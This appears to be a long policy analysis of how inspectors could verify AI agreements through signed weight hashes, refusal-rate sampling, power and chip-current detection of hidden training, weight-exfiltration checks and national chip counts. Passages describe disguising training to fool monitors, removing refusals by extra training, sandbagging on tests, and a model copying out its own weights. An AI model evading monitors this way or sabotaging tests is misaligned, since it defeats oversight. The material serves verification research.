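Scher and Thiergart consider the problem of checking that the tested model is the one serving customers mostly solved in principle. Their main approach uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code approved by both sides and hides the data inside from outsiders. The chip computes a hash of the weights and the code that runs them, once during the test and again while serving customers, and signs each hash with a secret key stored in the hardware. Inspectors can then compare the signed hashes to confirm that the same model ran both times, without seeing the weights or any customer's messages.

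When Scher and Thiergart published their report in November 2024, Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time. Nvidia had also not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks, a serious weakness when the party being checked owns the building. Scher and Thiergart expected a usable system to take one to four years and were unsure whether it would need new chips.

Hashes also match only if nothing in the model has changed, but developers revise their models constantly. The AI Security Institute, for instance, tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before OpenAI released the model later that month. A tamper-proof log of changes could show that the served model is a slightly altered copy of the tested one. The agreement would need to define "slightly" carefully, because a short round of extra training can remove a model's refusals while changing little else.

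Until such tools exist, inspectors could sit beside the developer's staff during tests, or send the same questions to the public service later and compare the answers. The second method is cheap and reveals few secrets. But a dishonest developer could recognise the inspectors' accounts and give them a safer model than other customers get, so the inspectors would need to use ordinary accounts.

The same approach would work for safeguards. Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help on OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. Inspectors who sent 50 comparable requests would expect about 46 refusals from Astra and 30 from GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, so even a small test could reveal that a company had weakened its model's safeguards.

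At a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker would have nearly a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if each attempt were independent. The company therefore also has to watch for repeated attempts. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers higher risk and has expanded its monitoring of them. An agreement could require such measures, and inspectors could test whether the company restricts an account that keeps trying jailbreaks.

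Many companies also run separate filters on requests and answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking these filters by rerunning them, in a data centre that both sides trust, on a sample of past requests. If a company had switched the filter off for 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If it had switched the filter off for only one request in a million, the chance would be about 0.03%. Random samples can therefore expose general carelessness, but they would almost certainly miss a special arrangement for one customer, such as the state's own hackers.

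Inspectors also need to know about every running copy of the model, since a company could filter the copies it declares and run an undeclared one without filters. The secure data centres in Scher and Thiergart's plan for checking safety cases would also help with this, provided even the developer's staff could not remove the weights.

Scher and Thiergart propose shared channels for companies and individuals to report misuse anonymously. They also propose protecting whistleblowers, including by offering asylum, and interviewing staff on neutral ground. None of this requires new technology. Evidence from victims provides another check. If a company reports no misuse but several victims find traces of its model in their systems, inspectors have reason to ask why. This check is less useful for attacks with open models, because no provider has a record to compare. Sperisen and colleagues also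 saw one AI model build on the progress another had made inside a target, which would make it harder to tell whose model had done what.

Even an authentic test may be a poor one. Testers may lack the time or access to draw out everything a model can do, and a developer could train the model to perform badly on tests. Evidence that a model can do something dangerous is therefore more reliable than evidence that it cannot. Scher and Thiergart expect the technical problem of running a secure test to be much easier than the scientific problem of designing a good one.

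### What privacy and secrecy rule out

No government is likely to let a rival's inspectors read users' requests in bulk, even though that would be the most direct way to find misuse. The logs contain medical questions, business plans and perhaps the work of government departments, and inspectors could pass any of it to their own intelligence services. Inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret. Questions about weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a company that saw the test in advance could train its model to pass.

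The remaining methods report a result without revealing the records or model behind it. A company can share totals, such as the number of accounts it suspended for attempted cyberattacks, and a sealed computer can check them against a sample of the records. Scher and Thiergart also imagine an AI system, trusted by both sides, that tests a model and reports only the outcome. This system could run more demanding tests than a fixed list of questions, including training the model further, but neither side could rely on it until it was competent and hard to manipulate.

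Secrecy makes misuse by states especially hard to detect. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites so that inspectors can enter without seeing unrelated secrets. They also note that cyber operations are among the uses of advanced AI that foreign intelligence services may find hardest to detect. Such an agreement can therefore provide good evidence about how companies treat the public, but much weaker evidence about what a government does with its own copy of a model.

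### What training limits and chip counts still do

The cost of the British network test shows how few chips misuse can require. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra attack cost $168. If all of that had gone on renting H100 chips at an assumed $3 an hour, it would have paid for 56 chip-hours, or fewer than four chips for the 15.4 hours of the attack. A large model may need more chips than that to run at all, but on a hosted service many users share them. At that rate, a thousand simultaneous attacks would use about 3,600 chips, roughly one in 5,500 of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

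Controlling the chips that run a model is only slightly more promising. Scher and Thiergart think states might be able to restrict a model that needs more than 64 leading AI chips to run, though with great difficulty. They consider such control infeasible for a model that runs on consumer hardware, because inspectors would have to supervise an enormous number of ordinary computers.

A limit on training can still delay the first model with a dangerous ability, and until that model exists, nobody can publish it, steal it or resell access to it. The British tests suggest how much such a delay might help. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into the much better defended one. A limit that delayed this advance by six months would have nearly doubled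 the time organisations had to find forgotten keys and repair old systems.

An agreement could delay dangerous models only temporarily, because developers need less and less compute to reach a given ability. The delay would also do little good if nobody used the time. Since good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks that the NCSC has seen, the agreement could include commitments to repair critical systems. Inspectors could check those repairs without learning anything about a rival's AI.

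## Preventing loss of control: checking training runs and model weights

An agreement to prevent loss of control has to start with training, because rules that applied only from public release would come too late. As soon as training produces a capable model, the company's staff can use it internally, perhaps giving it access to the company's code and chips and to its own weights. The company could lose control of the model at that stage, before any customer has used it.

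Starting there also makes inspection easier, because until a dangerous model exists, inspectors only need to check that nobody is making one. Once one exists, they also need to know what every copy of it is doing. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that states should stop before anyone trains such a model. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting training compute instead.

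### MIRI's proposed agreement

MIRI published this proposal in November 2025. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. The halt might have to last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections.

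The central rule bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues do not expect models trained below this limit with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, and they want a margin in case algorithms improve. The number is their best guess, and the right limit also depends on an agreement's other aims.

A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them have public weights. States cannot stop people from using these public models, but they can try to prevent major improvements to them.

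Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. Before starting, the developer would hand over its code, data and a compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The coalition would also learn from this monitoring how capable a model can now be trained with a given amount of compute, and could lower the thresholds if necessary. Smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen H100 chips take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to reach that level by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless.

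The agreement would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be at a declared, monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, although some would have to move small clusters into larger data centres. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and halt production wherever it could not track them. Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips too, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total.

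They give several reasons for the limit of 16. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A cluster that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes an illegal run impractical. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find.

The chip limit is less well suited to enforcing the post-training rule. At the same speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. The agreement also caps the memory of an unmonitored cluster at 1,280 gigabytes. That is too little for a trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight, but enough for smaller models. Someone could therefore break the post-training rule within a few months without exceeding the chip limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the limit might have to fall to eight, which would double the time needed.

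All these numbers would become less useful if developers needed less and less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run 81 times smaller would produce an equally capable model after four years. A single invention can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

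The agreement would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this might be feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an entirely new approach without anyone noticing.

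The proposal has large drawbacks, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The world would give up useful abilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues think these drawbacks are worth accepting because they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. Someone who puts the risk much lower might want a far weaker limit on training, but would still need a way to verify it.

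### Ruling out a large training run on known chips

The operator of a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s might claim only to run existing models for customers. At the speed MIRI assumes, the site could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, so it could complete about 250 forbidden runs of that size in 30 days. To rule out a single run in that time, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the site's computing.

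Scher and Thiergart describe how an operator could try to prove that it had not violated the agreement. The operator would add up the work that inspectors had verified, subtract that total from the most work its chips could have done, and show that the remainder was too small for a violation.

The evidence starts with a register of jobs. For a training job, the operator would record the data, the settings, the random numbers used and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would then choose short segments of the training at random and re-run them in a data centre that both sides trust, starting from one saved copy and checking that the result matched the next.

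Random checks would probably expose widespread false records, but they cannot find a job the operator left out of the register. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving the building. The operator could not rewrite its records later without creating a mismatch, and it would struggle to send out an undeclared job's results through the monitored cables. But the gateway would not directly detect the job while it was running.

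Even honest records do not match perfectly. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training that a company has outsourced, allows for honest runs producing slightly different numbers on different hardware. A checker must therefore accept a range of results, which leaves some room for cheating. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares 10^25 FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The unexplained difference is five times the size of the largest run that MIRI would allow.

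Limiting the links between chips could also make large training runs impractical. When many groups of chips train one model, each group works on different data and then has to share its proposed changes to the weights, called gradients. For a trillion-weight model, the gradients take up about two terabytes, which a 25-gigabit-per-second link would need almost 11 minutes to transfer. A typical training step takes about a second. Slow links would still be enough for answering customers, because the answers are mostly text and need very little capacity. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest groups of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without reading any code.

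This method works better for a high threshold than a low one. A single group of 128 H100s with no outside connection could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, but would need 25 years to reach 10^26. The limits would also block some legitimate work, such as generating video, and would become less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication.

Physical measurements can help detect training without relying on the operator's records. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls regularly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect this pattern. On simulated five-minute recordings, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on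 1% of recordings of permitted work. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs that used that disguise.

In small experiments, an operator using that disguise needed 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model. A company might be unwilling to use that much extra compute, but a determined government could. The increase is also far short of the hundredfold increase in difficulty that Scher and Thiergart want. The meter works by detecting a rhythm typical of training, so other work with a similar cycle would also set it off.

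Measurements on individual chips can be more precise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing into one Nvidia H200 chip for 23.4 hours. Kimpson gave the detection software examples of only the declared work (waiting, reading prompts and writing answers), and it flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

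The weak point is the recording of declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software can come to accept training as normal and raise no alarm later. Inspectors would therefore have to read the operator's code as they record, and repeat the process whenever the software changed substantially.

Detection software that learns from examples of both training and inference is easier to fool. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a method that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature and memory use. According to Kimpson and colleagues, software using such readings was right 98.2% of the time on ordinary workloads but only 43–87% of the time on the hardest disguised ones. The operator also controls the hardware that produces the readings.

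Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each method would take to develop date from November 2024:

| Method | What it requires | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of declared jobs | Detailed records from the operator | Under 1 year |
| Re-running part of the work | A data centre that both sides trust | 1–5 years |
| Limits on links between chips | Network equipment, cameras and inspections | Under 1 year |
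| Power and network signatures | Sensors and temporary access to code | Under 2 years |
| Secure devices attached to chips | New tamper-proof hardware | 2–5 years |
| Chips that can only do inference | New chip designs | 1–4 years |
| Switching chips off | Power readings or inspectors on site | Under 1 year |

Two years later, Kimpson's chip test covered a single chip running a small model, and the data-centre test used simulated power readings. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around chip- and sensor-based methods until there is much more research.

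Inspectors who live at the site and read the code could replace some of the missing technology, if the host country accepted the risk to its secrets. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, MIRI's agreement would require the operator to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this a reliable last resort because someone can cut the power to every chip at a monitored site.

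### Why reinforcement learning looks like inference

Most of these methods try to detect when a model's weights change. The weights change constantly during pretraining, but reinforcement learning is different. Most of its running time is spent generating attempts, which is inference, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from such training.

The experiments in *RollVerify* (2026) used a common arrangement in which the same chips alternate between running the model and training it. The model wrote eight attempts at each problem, and then the chips updated its weights. A detector could in principle catch these updates. For instance, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a rule that reclassifies a recording as training if the signal contains the brief dip that marks an update.

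A developer can also run the two activities on different chips. The chips that produce attempts then never update any weights, and from outside they may look just like chips that serve customers. Kimpson's software would have little to detect on those chips, since it looks for departures from ordinary inference and was not tested on reinforcement learning. The power meter might also fail, because a system that spends minutes on attempts between updates would not have a one-second rhythm. Limits on links would be less of an obstacle too, because attempts are mostly text and the chips producing them mainly need a fast connection when they receive new weights.

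To recognise reinforcement learning, inspectors therefore need to know whether the model's answers are sent out of the building to customers or scored and used for training. The register and the gateway could both help them find out. Inspectors could also take a hash of the weights at regular intervals. A change in the hash between approved versions would show that someone had updated the model. An unchanged hash would be weaker evidence that no training had taken place, because the operator could save the answers and use them to train a different model elsewhere.

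MIRI's definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning. The compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks should also count towards the limit, since a developer could otherwise leave most of its compute out of the total. But generating attempts looks like ordinary inference, so inspectors have to examine more inference as the rule covers more of this work.

### What inspectors can learn from weights

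Anyone who has a copy of the weights can skip the training run. Inspectors can confirm which data centres hold the copies that a developer declares, and who has access to them. They can compare hashes to check that the chips are running the approved version, as they would to prevent misuse. They can also test whether the security would stop a thief, a dishonest employee or the model itself from taking a copy.

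The last check matters because someone could copy the weights out of a data centre very quickly. A 100-gigabit link, which is typical for a data centre's outside connection, could carry a two-terabyte file in under three minutes. Limits on outgoing traffic would slow this down, but someone could still hide small pieces of the file in the model's answers to customers. To detect this, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that the company log every request and answer, along with the model version and the random numbers used. A separate computer would then re-run a random sample on a trusted copy and look for answers that the real model would not have produced. The sample must be unpredictable, because a thief who could predict it could hide the data in the answers that nobody checks.

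None of this can show that there is no hidden copy, and neither could any search. Inspectors can detect the removal of uranium from a declared store by weighing what is left, but copying a weights file leaves the original unchanged. The copy could be on a disk anywhere in the country, and inspectors who found it might not recognise it, since even a tiny edit would change its hash. A whistleblower could still reveal that a copy exists.

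Checks on weights are therefore most useful for models created after the agreement begins, because inspectors can be on site and watch the exits from the day training starts. For older models, it is safer to assume that hidden copies exist and to limit the chips that could run them. But a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight instead of two would take up 1,000 gigabytes and fit on a cluster that MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored. Such a cluster could run only a few copies at a time, which limits how much work a hidden model could do.

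### Models at work inside the company

The case for putting training first assumes that existing models are safe enough to run, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that verifying that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing something dangerous, such as research that leads to superintelligence. In August 2025, they saw no clear sign that existing models could contribute much to such research. They warn that once a model can, an agreement would also need controls on inference, which would be more invasive.

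Models have become much more capable since then. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-secured network in the British test, and a model that can do that might also be able to break out of its developer's systems. This makes it less safe to assume that only new training runs matter.

Companies also use models internally before they release them. An AI agent that writes a company's software or runs its experiments may have access to training code, passwords and large numbers of chips, which few outside customers would get. The 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, happened while AI agents were at work, not in training. A limit on training compute would not prevent such an incident if the model was already legal, nor would a rule triggered by public release if the incident happened before release.

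In the scoring model, the training rule had a value of 0.35 against loss of control and the deployment rule had a value of 0.12. Much of this gap arises because inspectors would detect only 30% of deployment rule breaches in time. Even if every path to loss of control broke the deployment rule, its value would rise only to 0.3. But if a dangerous model already exists, many paths no longer need a forbidden training run. If the share of paths that need one fell from 0.7 to 0.2, the training rule's value would drop to 0.10 and the deployment rule would become the better choice.

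An agreement could prepare for this by applying its checks from a model's first use inside the company. Before staff gave a new model access to training systems or the open internet, the developer would have to notify inspectors, test the model and show that it could monitor and shut down the model. Inspectors could then check that the monitoring was running and sample the agents' activity logs. Developers would probably resist these checks more than a check at release, because inspectors would see some of their most valuable research. But inspectors could find dangerous behaviour that a FLOP count would not reveal.

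### The objection that a state would train in secret

A state that wanted to break the agreement would probably avoid its declared data centres. MIRI argues that a secret run would still need chips, electricity and people, and that investigators can look for all of them. They would begin with chip makers' sales records and find out what happened to each large purchase. They would use satellite images and electricity data to find buildings with unusual power use. They might also visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had turned it into a data centre. Staff who reported a violation would receive protection and asylum. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would also investigate independently, using everything the technical body knew.

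Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those smaller than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their timetable for registration reaches clusters of 100 after 100 days and clusters of 16 only in the second year, although the agreement itself sets a 120-day deadline for all of them.

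Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that, as the compute needed for a violation falls, monitoring of known sites will keep working but the search for hidden chips will become unworkable. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner. Hidden chips are a serious problem for a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could reach in less than two weeks.

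If investigators suspected a site, they could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council that approves them would at first consist of only the United States and China, and both would have to agree, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem by requiring only a majority vote of a 15-state council. The United States and China might find that version harder to accept.

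MIRI also argues that cheating would make no sense, because superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. If a secret project were discovered, other states could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its chips. Scher and colleagues still list covert state projects among the ways their agreement could fail. The shared danger would deter only governments that believe in it. A government that expected to keep a superintelligence under its control would have the strongest reason to cheat, and it would probably take the most care to hide its chips.

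## Limiting a race: counting total computing power

States race because each fears what the other could do next. An agreement against racing therefore has to limit what each side could do, and rules on training are not enough. Suppose a state keeps a promise never to train a model above a certain size, but goes on buying chips and uses them for years to answer customers' questions and select advertisements. If it then leaves the agreement, it can switch the chips to training within days, use them for thousands of experiments at once, or run enormous numbers of copies of the best model it already has.

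At the end of 2025, five American companies held about 14 million H100-equivalents. Ten million of these, running at 40% of their peak speed, could repeat Grok 4's training computation in about 18 hours if they could all work on one job. If one copy of a model occupied one H100-equivalent, the same hardware could instead run ten million copies. A rival government has reason to worry about that capacity however the chips are being used today.

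*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that the number of advanced chips a nation has will become a measure of its power. Once AI agents can do the work of skilled staff, a country's labour force will depend partly on how many chips it can run them on.

### Four ways to limit the stock

The parties could set a ceiling, fix a ratio between their stocks, cap growth or control chip production. In the table, state A starts with 15 million H100-equivalents and state B with 2 million, roughly what the United States and China had at the end of 2025. The table shows the most each could hold after five years under the first three kinds of rule, with two versions of the growth cap.

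| Rule | State A | State B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 15 million each | 15 million | 15 million | None, if B can get the chips |
| Fixed ratio of 7.5 to 1 | No limit | A's stock divided by 7.5 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Growth of at most 50% a year | 114 million | 15 million | 7.5 to 1 |
| At most 1.5 million added a year | 22.5 million | 9.5 million | 2.4 to 1 |

A ceiling stops the leader from buying more. The other side still has a reason to buy up to the ceiling, but no longer has to fear that the leader will pull further ahead. If the parties set the ceiling at five million H100-equivalents, A would have to scrap or hand over ten million, which no government is likely to accept while the chips earn money.

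A ratio makes a sprint pointless because the other side is always allowed to expand in proportion, but both stocks can keep growing. A ratio is also harder to verify because it combines two uncertain counts. If each count could be 20% too high or too low, a measured ratio of 7.5 could mean a true ratio anywhere from 5 to about 11. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used this kind of limit, setting the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Many Japanese officers resented the smaller share, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

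A cap on growth slows the race without requiring anyone to give up chips. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), so even a 50% annual cap would slow growth sharply. But a 50% cap would let A add 7.5 million chips in the first year and B only one million. Allowing both sides the same number of new chips would let B catch up slowly while A keeps everything it has.

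A small team of inspectors could monitor most of the world's production of new AI chips, because only two or three companies make most of the fast memory these chips need, and factories in Taiwan package nearly all the advanced ones. A quota on these factories would limit every buyer at once, but it would not affect chips already made. Controls on factory equipment matter more in the long run, since a lithography machine can produce chips for many years, while a chip is useful for only a few. But a state without its own factories would depend on its rival's allies for chips, which gives it a strong reason to build its own.

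Any cap on yearly chip additions also needs some control over production, because inspectors can only check how many chips a state has added if they know how many the factories have made.

### Counting a country's chips

The calculation resembles the one nuclear inspectors use for uranium. A country's total is the chips it has made, those it has imported and those it rents abroad, minus those it has exported, those it rents out to foreigners and those that have failed or been scrapped. This total is then converted to H100-equivalents, and each step of the calculation has its own errors.

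**Production and sales.** Nvidia does not consistently report how many chips of each type it sells. Epoch AI therefore uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split the company's revenue among chip types, then divides by estimated prices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that sellers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. Assembly then adds to the delay before the chips are installed. The count excludes unsold chips in warehouses.

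Estimates for single companies are good enough to show large differences between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's stock at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Google's own TPU chips account for almost 4 million of these, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The estimates can also contain simple mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from a category of other owners, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

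An international body could avoid much of this guesswork by having factories report the serial number of every chip. It would also have to keep its count current as new chips ship. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as much as state B's entire stock in the example.

Customs records showed that the United States acquired 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 72% since 2022, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

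But customs records show where chips crossed a border, and the chips may stop there for some time. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so this stockpile could add almost a third to a Chinese stock of 2 million, depending on whether the agreement counts chips by owner, by location or only once they are installed.

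**Smuggling.** Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two independent ways. The first starts with known cases of chips disappearing from legitimate trade, which total about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one sells. The median estimates were close, at 530,000 and 700,000, but both ranges were very wide (180,000 to 1.6 million, and 230,000 to 2.3 million).

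Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling investigators miss. Before any discount for false allegations, the known cases would imply a total of about 350,000 if investigators had found 80% of the smuggling, and 2.8 million if they had found only 10%. Epoch AI assumed a detection rate of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion. One new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of an alleged scheme by executives of the server maker Supermicro.

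Inspectors with access could do better by comparing deliveries with the chips they find on site. According to press reports used by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Inspectors could investigate a gap like this one, of about 50,000 processors, though it does not prove smuggling. Chips that can confirm their own location would narrow the search further. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports growing interest in such checks among American policymakers.

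**Failures and retirement.** Public counts mostly ignore chips that have burned out, but for now this matters little. When the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, those more than three years old make up only about 3%, so the count would be nearly right even if all of them had failed.

A ceiling would change this. Once the stock of chips stops growing, owners replace a fifth of it every year if chips last five years. A state could report the old chips as scrapped, buy the permitted replacements and keep the old ones running. After two years it would be 40% over the limit, while its reported total still complied. Inspectors would therefore have to watch old chips being destroyed, or at least check their serial numbers, which nobody needs to do today.

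Weighting chips by speed makes a large difference to the total. According to 何, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power. Its average chip is therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

However, peak speed can understate how useful a chip is for running models. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its contemporary, the H200, but with high memory bandwidth, and running a model depends heavily on memory. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at inference. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Negotiators concerned mainly with how many copies of a model China could run might count each H20 as a full H100, which would raise ChinaTalk's estimate for China from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million H100-equivalents.

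Measures of total computing power also depend on the number format. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official said the country had 1,590,000 petaFLOPs a second of AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is about 800,000 H100-equivalents if the official meant 8-bit operations, which Epoch AI uses for its conversions, and 1.6 million if he or she meant 16-bit ones. An agreement would have to specify the format before anyone declared their computing power, and declarations should probably include memory as well as speed.

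ChinaTalk's full count looks like this:

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from the computing power that Chinese models need and got nearly the same figure. However, ChinaTalk says it is confident only to within a factor of ten, so nobody could tell from this table whether China was complying with a ceiling of 3 million.

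The range for legal purchases is narrow because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. The ranges for smuggled and rented chips are wide because smugglers have reasons to keep quiet and cloud companies have no duty to report. An agreement that required sellers and cloud companies to declare their customers could make much of the rented total as easy to count as the legal purchases.

### Chips rented abroad

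ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses a large cluster of AI chips in Johor, Malaysia, through the American company Oracle. A count by location, such as one based on customs records, would assign the chips to Malaysia. A count by owner would assign any that Oracle owns to the United States. A count by user would assign them to China, because the models they train or run belong to a Chinese company.

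The same problem arises within the United States. OpenAI owns almost none of the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents it was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) derives that figure from the company's power supply, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and gets nearly the same result from OpenAI's spending on cloud services. If a limit counted only the chips a company owns, OpenAI's total would be close to zero. Microsoft and Oracle own many of the chips OpenAI uses, so counting chips by both owner and user would count those chips twice.

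Drafters could solve this by recording each large cluster's owner, location and main user, and counting the cluster against only one party's limit. For an agreement on racing, that should usually be the party that controls the chips, meaning it could decide to use them for a sprint and keep using them if others objected.

The United States has been moving in this direction. Its original controls on AI chips covered exports to certain countries. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) reports that guidance from 31 May 2026 confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need a licence, wherever they are. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 had already required some exporters to list remote users with ties to China.

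Another American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Advanced AI chips now need a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if the chips are outside China and have no Chinese owner (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to this computing power.

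Moonshot's expectation is a good reason to count rented chips, since they help determine how fast a rival can build models. It also shows why an agreement should not treat them exactly like domestic chips. A foreign government can cut off a Chinese company's access to rented chips, but it canneasily disable chips inside China. Rented chips therefore add a lot to how fast a state can build models in normal times, but much less to how fast it can do so after breaking an agreement, when the host is likely to switch them off. An agreement could reflect this by having states declare rented chips separately and giving those chips a lower weight.

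The amounts are large enough for the choice to matter. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a forecast that Chinese companies would rent the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s abroad by the end of 2027, up from a million in 2026. The forecast came out in October, before the new rule, so the real figure may be much lower. Nobody outside the cloud industry can easily check the figure. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say.

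### Why chip counts suit this aim

A chip count says nothing about what the chips are doing, but that matters much less when the rival fears what they could do.

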